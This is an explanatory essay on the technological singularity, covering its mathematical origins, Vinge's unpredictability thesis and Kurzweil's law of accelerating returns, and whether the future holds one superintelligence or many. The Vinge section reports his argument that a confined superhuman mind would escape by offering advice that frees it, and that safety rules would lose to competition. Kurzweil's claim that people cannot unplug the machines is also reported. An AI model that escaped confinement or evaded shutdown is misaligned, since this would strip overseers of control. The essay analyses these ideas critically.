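# One superintelligence or many: the technological singularity as forecast and as myth

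## What "singularity" means, and two ways a future can be singular

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machine intelligence drives change too fast or too deep for people to predict or follow. The best-known versions come from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist who wrote an influential paper on it in 1993, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicts dates by plotting technological progress on curves. Much of the idea's force comes from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. In the usual story, this leads to a superintelligence, an AI system (or a group of them) far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, and very often to one such system dominating everything else.

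Sceptics doubt the speed, the domination, or both. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it comes from the word "singularity", which writers borrowed from mathematics and physics and then used for several different things.

### Two borrowed images

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving properly, most simply because it has no finite value there. For example, 1 divided by x is 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but the formula gives no value at x = 0, even though zero is an ordinary number.

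The other image is the black hole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) defines a black hole as a region of spacetime from which nothing, not even light, can escape. A spacetime singularity is a breakdown in the structure of spacetime itself, and a typical black hole has one at its centre. Popular writing on the technological singularity tends to merge the two. A writer who warns that nobody can see past the singularity is, strictly, describing the event horizon, the boundary that hides the inside of a black hole from observers outside. PBS's *Are singularities real* likens crossing it to jumping into a river above a waterfall, where the water runs faster than anyone can swim. The singularity lies further in, where general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives an infinite density.

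Many physicists take the infinity in a singularity as a sign that general relativity is failing at that point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An early model of the atom also contained singularities, and physicists concluded at once that the model was wrong, according to an essay from the Institute for Advanced Study. Quantum theory later gave a better description without them. On this reading, a singularity is a place where a description stops working, and what is really there may be finite. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) uses the word in much the same way, for a point where "our models must be discarded".

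### Growth that never reaches infinity, and growth that does

An exponential curve has no singularity, although people often describe the singularity as the result of exponential growth. The curve gets steep, but its value is finite at every date.

Suppose technological capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate of 0.1 times its present level. After t years it is e^(0.1t), which is about 2.7 in year 10. If it instead grows at 0.1 times the *square* of its level, the solution is 1/(1 − 0.1t). The denominator reaches zero in year 10, so capability grows without limit as that year approaches.

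| Year | Growth of 0.1 × level | Growth of 0.1 × level squared |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | no finite value |

The exponential quantity doubles every 6.9 years forever. The other takes 5 years to double, then 2.5, then 1.25, and infinitely many of these shrinking intervals fit inside a decade. Squaring isn't necessary for this. With the level raised to the power 1.1, the curve still diverges, but in year 100. The effect depends on whether growth per unit speeds up as the quantity increases.

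The human population once looked like a real case. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates of world population and found that it went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They reasoned that people, unlike bacteria, can cooperate and invent, so more people make further growth easier. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the doubling times the formula implies: about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016, and six months, less than the length of a pregnancy, by the end of 2025.

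A little over 8 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026. The population mathematician Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact date was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the calculation had an error margin of five and a half years either way. The formula's projections still stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, shows where the acceleration stopped. The population took 121 years to go from 1 billion to 2 billion, 48 years to reach 4 billion, and another 48 to reach 8 billion. The last two doublings took the same time, which is the pattern of exponential growth.

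Cohen objects that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Hart, more charitably, points out that the three researchers named halving the birth rate as one solution. Both comments are fair, because the article mentioned this remedy but the equation left it out. The case is awkward for anyone who reads a date off a curve of technological progress, since three decades of good predictions did not make the singularity any more real.

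### The sentence in von Neumann's obituary

The word "singularity" entered discussions of human history through a memorial article. John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing, died in February 1957, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote an account of his life for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology and ways of living were changing ever faster. He wrote that this gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in the form people know.

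That one sentence is the whole passage. Ulam gave no date for the conversation and did not mention thinking machines. In the sentence before it, he quoted von Neumann directly, on the fear that humanity might one day lose its interest in science. Here he paraphrased, so nobody can be sure which of the two men chose the word "singularity". The letters between Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that Ulam sent the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer a draft at the end of December 1957, apologising that it was "written in haste". The draft already contained the singularity sentence, and Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word of the article.

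"Essential singularity" is a technical term in the theory of complex functions. It names a point near which a function comes as close as you like to every possible value, so there is no trend to follow, not even towards infinity. Ulam may have meant only "fundamental" by "essential". On the next page, though, he described how von Neumann drew on his knowledge of history to forecast events by "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is known, but it cannot extend the function to an essential singularity. Ulam did not connect the two phrases, but they fit together. He also recorded that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were right, but that the calamity von Neumann thought extremely likely soon after the war never came.

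A quarter of a century later, Vinge gave the word its present meaning. The earliest quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry is from his January 1983 piece in *Omni*, which includes the black-hole comparison. In a 2001 interview that the dictionary also quotes, Vinge traced the phrase "technological singularity" to a 1982 panel. He said that von Neumann's idea was not quite his own. As Vinge read him, von Neumann expected progress in general to go beyond what people could know, whereas for Vinge the cause had to be something smarter than a human being.

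### Three ideas under one word

By 2007 the word covered so much that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, tried to sort it out. In a post for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) he separated three schools of thought, and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one. (He also credited Vinge with coining the word. That is right for the full phrase, but Ulam had "singularity" in print in 1958.)

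Accelerating change, which Yudkowsky associated with Kurzweil, is the idea that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. In its strong form, the idea is that this acceleration follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and that forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

Vinge's school, which Yudkowsky called the event horizon, holds that something smarter than people will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, just as you could not know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move unless you played as well as Deep Blue.

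The remaining idea is Good's intelligence explosion, the rapid rise in capability that would follow if each round of self-improvement came faster than the last. Yudkowsky compared the strong version to a nuclear chain reaction, in which every improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each round takes as long as the one before, that condition produces only exponential growth. Growth that reaches infinity in a finite time also requires the rounds to get shorter, and in any actual machine physical limits would stop it before then.

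Yudkowsky complained that people mix these ideas together. He argued that their core claims support one another but their strong claims contradict one another. For example, anyone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts Vinge, who thinks such predictions are impossible. They also contradict the idea of an intelligence explosion, after which progress would outpace the old trend.

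Each of the three ideas could come true without the others. Technology might keep accelerating along predictable curves, with humans doing all the inventing and no superior mind ever appearing. Or engineers might, after decades of slow work, build one machine wiser than any person and then find that improving it further is even harder. People could not predict its decisions, but the pace of change would stay the same. An intelligence explosion could also follow a long technological standstill, with no earlier trend pointing to it, and lead to a predictable outcome that its builders had specified. Evidence for one idea is therefore not automatically evidence for the others. For instance, a chart of accelerating progress does not show whether AI has begun to improve itself.

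### One break, or one ruler

The word "singular" is also ambiguous in a way that Yudkowsky's division does not cover. It can mean "without parallel", and every version of the singularity is singular in that sense, because history breaks once and things are different afterwards. But it can also mean "not plural", and many versions of the story end with a single agent in charge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. The mathematical and physical concepts of a singularity have nothing to do with the number of agents.

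The two senses can combine in four ways.

| | One agency ends up on top | Power stays spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp break | One laboratory's system improves itself within weeks and passes every rival | Many systems, under different owners, cross the same threshold at about the same time |
| Slow change | A company or state gains a little every year until nobody can overrule it | AI spreads through the economy over decades, as electricity did |

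The top left corner is the familiar story. Vinge's own paper helps with the one beside it, because two of the four routes to superhuman intelligence he listed (close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain) could well produce many superhuman people instead of one supreme machine. The slow rise of a single ruler deserves more attention than it gets. Rome took more than two centuries to absorb the Mediterranean, and a power that grew like that through AI might never give observers a year to mark as the singularity, even though the world would end up with only one ruler.

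The growth curves above partly explain why people move so readily from the break to the ruler. If a rival grows by the same rule as the leader but starts at 0.9 instead of 1, the leader stays 11% ahead forever under exponential growth. Under the squared rule, the leader is about twice the rival's size by year 9 and twelve times by year 9.9. Growth that diverges turns a small head start into an enormous one, but only if the two grow separately. A rival who can copy or buy the leader's discoveries may stay close.

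Whether an intelligence explosion happens in one place is a separate question. Yudkowsky gave local and distributed explosions their own section in a later treatise. The answer may depend largely on what the self-improvement has to include. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes one that needs only better software, another that also needs better chip designs, and a third that also needs AI to improve chip manufacturing. A single company could conceivably manage the software version in secret. An explosion that required better chip manufacturing would probably involve many other parties, each with some bargaining power.

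The singular vision is a future in which one AI system, or one group controlling it, holds most of the power. The plural vision is a future in which many different AI systems, people and institutions hold power and limit one another. Someone who holds the plural vision can still expect change to be fast and the result to be unsafe or unfair. The two visions differ in how power is distributed, not in how many machines there are. A million copies of one model, all under one company's orders, fit the singular vision, while a dozen systems whose owners can refuse one another's demands fit the plural one.

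## Vernor Vinge's singularity as a limit to prediction

Vinge met the problem as a fiction writer, long before he had a name for it. In 1966 the magazine *Analog* published his story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee given human intelligence. The obvious sequel would have been about the first human to get the same treatment. Vinge never wrote it, but he once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell turned it down. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on reasoning about minds smarter than one's own, includes Vinge's account of the rejection letter, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

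An author can easily give a character great strength or a very long life, but not ideas that the author cannot have. The author can cheat, for example by spending a month on a reply that the character makes at once, but this only makes the character think faster. In his 1983 *Omni* piece, Vinge argued that writers face the same difficulty with the future as a whole. In the passage that appears in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he advised other writers that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between for its world to stay intelligible.

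### Why the models would fail

Anyone who forecasts human affairs, such as car sales or the course of a war, assumes that the people involved will think roughly as people always have. Past records are useful because the same kind of mind produced them. Vinge expected technology to create greater minds, which would then take over the inventing. Records of human behavior would be a poor guide to what those minds would do. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he said that the future would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from people.

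The 1993 paper adds an argument about speed. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works. Vinge wrote that people can simulate the results of an action in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would open a similar gap between themselves and people, and could set off Good's intelligence explosion.

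Vinge saw that speed alone would not put the future beyond understanding. He called a human-like mind running very fast "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Minds with "strong superhumanity" would differ in kind, and he expected them to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows and to copy, merge and resize parts of themselves. Much of what people know about one another, including about promises and punishment, assumes separate persons who last. Vinge concluded that even the usual ideas of good and evil would fit the new era badly. These forecasts are surprisingly specific, given that he also described "an opaque wall across the future".

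### The four routes

The familiar machine that surpasses its makers is only the first of the four routes in the 1993 paper. Sorted by how they might distribute power, they look like this:

| Route | What becomes superhuman | Singular or plural |
|---|---|---|
| Computers "wake up" | A machine | Singular if one builder gets far ahead, plural if several succeed together |
| Large networks "wake up" with their users | Machines and a great many people in combination | Perhaps one mind, but without a single owner |
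| Very close links between people and computers | The users | Plural, unless only a few can get the links |
| Biological improvement of the brain | People | Plural, on the same condition |

Retellings tend to keep only the first row. Vinge had already written in 1993 that people who talk about creating superhuman beings usually imagine an AI project. He thought the internet was moving fastest of all the projects he listed and might bring about the singularity first. Gizmodo summarised a later version of his list, which had five scenarios he thought possible by 2030. The added scenario was a collective one, "Digital Gaia", in which the network of small processors embedded in everyday objects becomes superhuman.

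The network route is hard to classify as one superintelligence or many because it might not contain a definite number of minds. Vinge explored this in a 1996 essay that he attached to his 1998 replies to critics. He used bacteria and business corporations as models. Bacteria pass genes across very different types, and the losers of a competition often contribute to later solutions. A corporation can grow, shrink or fail while much of its knowledge survives elsewhere. He then imagined a worldwide system with billions of nodes, many of them superhuman, which would join to solve a hard problem and then split into smaller minds, perhaps of human size. He hoped that this world "need not be a cruel" one. It has no ruler, but its members may not stay separate long enough to check one another's power, as the plural vision requires them to.

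### Amplifying people

Vinge called the human routes intelligence amplification, which meant using technology to raise the abilities of people and groups. He thought this would very likely be much easier than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. Improving a working mind should take less effort than finding out what a mind is and then building one. He thought that even in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

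Vinge's suggested projects were often modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of one human and one computer, and decision software to take guidance from its users as well as give them answers. He thought a direct link to the brain would be valuable to stroke victims even at 100 bits per second. A connection through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but engineers would first have to understand the fine structure of vision and place a huge web of electrodes with great precision.

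Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be safer, since people would take part in the change, but by the end of the discussion he claimed only that the proposals might provide more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people have evolved to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human. The objection about elites also makes it harder to equate amplification with a future of many superintelligences. If the devices are expensive, or one state controls them, starting with human beings could still lead to a single superintelligence.

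### Locks and rules

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results before use. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did, so that one minute for the masters was nearly two years for the prisoner. Vinge thought that over a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free.

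Vinge also doubted that builders could write safe rules into the machine's mind. Rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than an unrestricted machine, and human competition would favour the more dangerous one. He argued similarly that governments could not stop the singularity, since a ban would only ensure that someone else got the technology first. Both arguments assume several builders who cannot hold one another to an agreement. A single builder without rivals could accept the weaker machine, and so could a group with an enforceable agreement. The outcome Vinge presented as inevitable therefore depends on politics, which people can still try to change.

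### The dates, and what he thought might go wrong

In March 1993 Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He relied largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, although experts disagreed widely about how much hardware a mind needs. He described a 1992 workshop where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while others suspected a factor of ten billion. Most accepted an estimate of ten to forty years to parity. In notes from 2003, included in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he still considered his range reasonable.

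The thirty years ended in March 2023, a year before Vinge died. As of December 2026, the wider range has four years left. The strongest AI systems do mathematics and programming that few people could match, but they are less dependable at open-ended research, and people still decide what to build. Vinge's condition was that greater-than-human intelligence drive progress, and that has not clearly happened. A 25-year range is generous, but his forecast looks more plausible now than it did for most of the time since he made it.

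Vinge also named signs that the singularity was approaching, which are easier to check. In 1998 he wrote that if programmers went on building systems by deterministic engineering, he would bet against the singularity. If the most powerful systems instead came from unpredictable, biological methods, the singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe those systems in animal terms. That sign has appeared. Neural networks, which developers train on data instead of programming their behaviour line by line, began to take over AI research in 2012, fourteen years after he wrote. Another of his signs, lasting technological unemployment as opposed to jobs moving between industries, has not appeared on a large scale.

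The first sign mattered to him because software was his main doubt. In his 1993 paper he had considered that hardware might stop improving when its design became too complicated to automate. By 2003 he thought he had missed the strongest argument against the singularity, that people might get all the hardware they needed and never learn to organise it. He half-jokingly called this "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. If hardware doubles in power every two years, its logarithm rises by a fixed amount in that time, so software would improve linearly while hardware improved exponentially, and there would be no runaway.

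In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) developed this doubt into a scenario. Large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers then stop paying for faster chips, and hardware stops improving before it reaches any physical limit. He called this period the Age of Failed Dreams, and imagined elderly nerds in 2040 wondering what had happened to the singularity. He saw three possibilities after that: a return to nuclear standoff, a long golden age with a smaller and richer population, or repeated collapse and recovery. He found the cycle of collapses much more plausible than the golden age, but still regarded the singularity as the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

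Vinge thought prediction was a problem in this future too. He noted that people have "essentially one experiment to observe", so they cannot know how dangerous a nuclear standoff is or how quickly a civilisation recovers. He wanted self-sufficient settlements away from Earth partly so that people could compare the results of hundreds of separate human histories.

### Detail and outline

Vinge stated the limit on prediction in stronger and weaker forms. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived by Elon University, he said that things were "completely unknowable beyond that point". For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and 13 did. In his replies, Vinge observed that unknowability had drawn more criticism than the possibility of machine minds. He settled for the milder claim that progress would become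 "qualitatively less understandable", although his intuition still favoured the stronger one.

Hanson objected to comparing people facing superhumans with goldfish facing people. Goldfish seem unable to understand anything abstract, but people can, so they might grasp the general nature of a greater mind, even if slowly. Vinge had no decisive answer. He had come to think it plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no cleverer than a person, but would receive extraordinarily good intuitions from the rest of the system.

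People have also long predicted the actions of those who know more than they do. A patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning can still predict that the surgeon will try to stop the bleeding. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, provides a more exact example. Suppose it has 20 legal moves and you, having no idea which it will choose, give each a probability of 5%. Arbital's article compares it with an imaginary player, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random using your probabilities. Your predictions for each move are the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. You can predict the result because you know what Deep Blue is trying to do and how well it does it, so someone who can't predict the details may still be able to predict the outcome.

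Vinge relied on this kind of reasoning himself. He could not know what advice the imprisoned mind he imagined would give, but he was confident that it would escape. After the 2007 talk, someone asked how long AI systems would be clever enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted the talk, he answered "About four hours". He was presumably joking, but he was still forecasting how long that stage would last.

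The best reply on Vinge's behalf is that chess makes prediction unusually easy. Deep Blue's programmers chose its goal, and everyone knew what winning meant. Its options were also limited. A novice facing a strong program can't imagine everything it might do on the board but, in the example from Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, knows that it won't knock the board over. A superintelligence acting in the world might have an unknown goal and options that nobody had thought of. Even a correct forecast of its success could leave out most of what people wanted to know. Someone sure that Deep Blue will win still doesn't know which pieces will be left on the board, because the program protects pieces only when doing so helps it win.

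The strong claim therefore fails as a general rule, but it may hold for a superintelligence whose goals are unknown. The number of superintelligences matters too. Bostrom, who also took part in the 1998 debate, thought that if several competed, economics would predict some of their behaviour. A forecast about a single ruling superintelligence depends on one set of goals, and a mistake about them ruins it. If there were many, a forecaster could misjudge the goals of several and still expect trade, threats and bargains, much as economists can predict how a shortage affects prices without knowing any particular buyer. This would be little help with the merging minds of Vinge's 1996 essay, because the parties to a bargain must remain separate long enough to keep it.

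## Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil thinks people can see some way past the singularity. Vinge tried to imagine what greater minds would do and concluded that he couldn't, whereas Kurzweil measures how machines have improved and extends the trend. He began doing this to time his own inventions. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) explained that most inventions fail because they come too early or too late, so around 1980 he started collecting data to predict what technology would be able to do by the time he finished a project. The trends looked so regular to him that he came to call them the law of accelerating returns, which he developed in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

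### Tools that build better tools

The law of accelerating returns is the claim that progress speeds up because each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next. Engineers design chips on computers, so a faster computer helps them design one that is faster still. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats this as a property of evolution in general, with technology as the continuation of biology. In his chronology, the first cells took billions of years, the great changes of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000 a major change took a century or two, and by 2000 only a few years.

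Any single method improves slowly at first, then fast, and then levels off, which makes an S-curve on a graph. Kurzweil argues that progress continues because a new method takes over when the old one nears its limit. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes in the 1950s, they had a strong reason to develop transistors. He counts five such methods in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the last. In 2001 he expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to follow. But a strong reason to look for a successor doesn't guarantee that anyone will find one, and four successful transitions in one industry are a small sample.

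Kurzweil's best-known figure is that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Doubling the rate every decade gives about that number. The first decade counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40, and so on up to 10,240 for the last, for a total of 20,460. This method overstates the total because it applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000 years. A bigger problem is that nobody has a unit of progress that can measure both the wheel and the World Wide Web.

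In 2001 Kurzweil applied the law to all of technology, but by 2010 he had limited it to information technologies. Critics had asked where the eight-blade razors were, and he replied that shavers were "not (yet) an information technology". He thought medicine had recently become one, because biologists could now read the genome and test treatments on computers.

### The equations

The model in the 2001 essay starts with two quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

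V = a × W

rate of change of W = b × V

Substituting the first line into the second gives a growth rate for W of a × b times its current level. This is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time.

The data seemed to show something faster. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. He therefore added spending on computers, which grows exponentially as they become more useful. If spending grows as e^(gt), the second equation becomes:

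rate of change of W = a × b × e^(gt) × W

Now the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and the solution is a double exponential, W = W₀ × e^((ab/g)(e^(gt) − 1)). With a × b at 0.1 per year and g at 0.05, the first doubling takes 6 years and the next three take 4.6, 3.7 and 3.1. (The last line of Kurzweil's own derivation contains a slip, which makes the growth rate rise in a straight line. His equation does give the double exponential he wanted.)

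The doublings get shorter, but only finitely many fit into any finite period, so W is finite at every date. This result assumes that V is proportional to W. Kurzweil calls that assumption conservative, since in practice one innovation multiplies the effect of another. But if every unit of knowledge multiplied computing power by a fixed factor, the model would diverge, like the squared growth described earlier. Kurzweil does not want that result, and he writes in the essay that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) told the writer Kevin Kelly that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, and that seeing past the horizon was difficult but not impossible.

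Some critics have taken the law to imply infinite progress by a finite date. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an online appendix, the historian Michael Bess examines Kurzweil's claim that the whole twentieth century amounts to 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000, and that the next two equal amounts of progress would take 14 and then 7 years. Bess finds that this soon becomes absurd. If the steps kept halving, infinitely many would fit before 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, successive portions of 20 years' progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals shrink more and more slowly, so progress never becomes infinite by any finite date.

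### What a thousand dollars buys

Kurzweil fitted a formula to his data on computers. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is 10 to the power of

6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

For 2000 the exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, which gives 2.5 billion calculations per second. For 1900 it is 6 − 11 = −5, or one calculation every 28 hours.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time at that date |
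|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 14 months |
| 2023 | 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2 × 10^24 | 8 months |
| 2100 | 2 × 10^58 | 4 months |

To compare this with a brain, Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The formula reaches that level late in 2023.

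Hardware has fallen behind Kurzweil's formula. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top consumer graphics card, went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599 and performs about 83 trillion standard 32-bit calculations per second. That is roughly 5 × 10^13 calculations per second for $1,000, and the formula gives almost 200 times as much for the same month. Less precise arithmetic, which suits neural networks, closes part of the gap. The card was only seven years behind the formula, which reaches 5 × 10^13 in 2015. Kurzweil made the same point about his estimate of the brain's computing power, arguing that on a curve this steep, being wrong by a factor of a hundred moves the date by only a few years. His dates therefore depend much more on whether the curve continues than on his estimate of the brain.

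The growth can't continue to the bottom of the table. Tyler Emerson, who defended Kurzweil in the comments on John Quiggin's *Singularity draft review* (2005), cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most about 10^50 calculations per second. Under the formula, $1,000 would buy that speed by about 1 January 2090. In 2001 Kurzweil thought computing would not approach its physical limits this century, but in 2010 he expected it to reach them late in the century.

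### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

Kurzweil's curve has no special point that would date the singularity, so he had to choose a threshold. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarises his reasoning in the 2005 book. He rejected the early 2030s because the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. He chose the mid-2040s, when he expected the computing capacity built each year to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence when he wrote the book.

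Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on his judgment of how much change counts as a singularity. He set the threshold at a factor of a billion, but the mathematics doesn't require that figure. If capacity doubles every year, it grows by a factor of a thousand in ten years, so a threshold of a million would have put the singularity in the mid-2030s and a threshold of a trillion in the mid-2050s.

The 2029 date, for human-level AI, is a more ordinary kind of forecast. Kurzweil expected affordable hardware to match the brain first and the software to follow. Fourmilab's review of the 2005 book gives his dates as about 2020 for the hardware and about 2030 for a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.

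Kurzweil most favoured creating the software by copying the brain's design. He expected scientists to scan a frozen brain slice by slice, and by about 2030 to send billions of robots the size of blood cells through the capillaries of a living one. No such robots exist. In the 2001 essay, he also mentions training large neural networks to understand language. He expected computers to read on their own during the 2010s, and then to go through all the world's books, magazines and journals. This is a good description, almost twenty years in advance, of how developers built language models.

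### A future with many minds in it

Kurzweil's singularity involves large numbers of enhanced people, whereas many retellings centre on one runaway machine. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecast that by 2045 people will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold "by merging with the intelligence we have created". In the 2001 essay he illustrates the acceleration with a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent as today's and working a thousand times as fast. They would soon find ways to improve themselves, and once they were running a million times as fast, they would make a century of progress in an hour. In Kurzweil's version of this loop, people with mostly non-biological brains do the improving, rather than a machine as in Good's.

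Kurzweil expects the machines to be numerous too. His company spent years teaching one research computer to recognise speech, but any other computer could then load the result in seconds. If all skills spread like this, billions of machines could master everything that people and machines know. Most intelligence would eventually be non-biological, but he insists that the civilisation would remain human, since it would descend from human minds and designs. He thinks the greater minds would seem like "transcendent servants" to people who chose to stay unenhanced, and could look after them with a trivial part of their power. He also says that progress will get out of human control and that people's power to unplug the machines is an illusion.

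Kurzweil envisions many enhanced minds, but his vision counts as plural only if power is spread among them. He expects wide access mainly because computing will become cheap, and he predicted that by 2037 one cent would buy the computing power of a human brain. But someone with a billion times as much money could still buy a billion times as much computing, and whoever controlled the source from which everyone downloaded their skills would have great influence over them. Kurzweil seems to expect information technology to disperse power. He lists among the successes of his first book the forecast that decentralised communication would bring a wave of democracy and sweep away the Soviet Union. That is one encouraging case, but the technology at the time did not yet enhance anyone's mind.

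### Choosing the points on the line

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, objects that the milestones in Kurzweil's long history of evolution were selected to fit a line. This could happen without any intent to mislead. Suppose a historian picks important events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so change appears to speed up tenfold each time, whatever the events were. People remember the recent past in more detail, so their lists tend to follow this pattern. A writer in 1900 could have listed the railway, telegraph and telephone and concluded that history was accelerating towards 1900.

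In his 2005 book, Kurzweil answers the objection with fifteen lists of milestones, mostly compiled by other people, that produce a similar line when plotted. The lists show that he didn't invent the pattern, but the other people's lists could easily share the bias. His computing data are better evidence because calculations per second per dollar mean the same thing in 1950 as in 2000.

In *futurist predictions*, Dan Luu (2022) argues that Kurzweil chose his points there as well, by joining a series of measurements from silicon chips to one much older point and treating the resulting bend as permanent. The complaint doesn't fit the 2001 graph, which has 49 machines and five technologies. Luu is more persuasive about causes. At the time, people in the semiconductor industry generally expected the unusually fast gains to be temporary and smaller transistors to stop bringing the usual increases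 in performance. Luu remembers this being taught to undergraduates. Kurzweil extended the curve without asking what was producing it, and the graphics card is an example of the error that resulted.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed the software side of the forecast in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software that people can get only by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that understanding the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science. They expected a "complexity brake" instead. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they observe that the brain's structure gets harder to understand as scientists learn more about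 it.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book and had cited only the 2001 essay. He mainly argued that the brain must be simpler than it looks, because its design has to fit into the genome, which compresses to tens of millions of bytes. He could also cite the Human Genome Project, a precedent from the 2001 essay. Critics had calculated that the project would take thousands of years at the scanning speeds of the time, but it finished slightly early.

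The genome precedent is weaker than it seems, because geneticists knew from the start roughly how long the genome was and needed little more than faster machines. Allen and Greaves were describing a problem that grows as people work on it. They may well have been right about the brain, which neuroscientists still can't explain in detail. But AI developers took the third route, building from scratch without waiting for an explanation, and got much further than slow progress in neuroscience would have suggested.

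### Who would use all that computing

In his 2005 review, the Australian economist Quiggin accepted that computing might keep getting cheaper at the same pace and asked how this would affect the economy. The effect depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. At an elasticity of 1, a fall in price leaves total spending unchanged, because people buy just enough extra to offset it.

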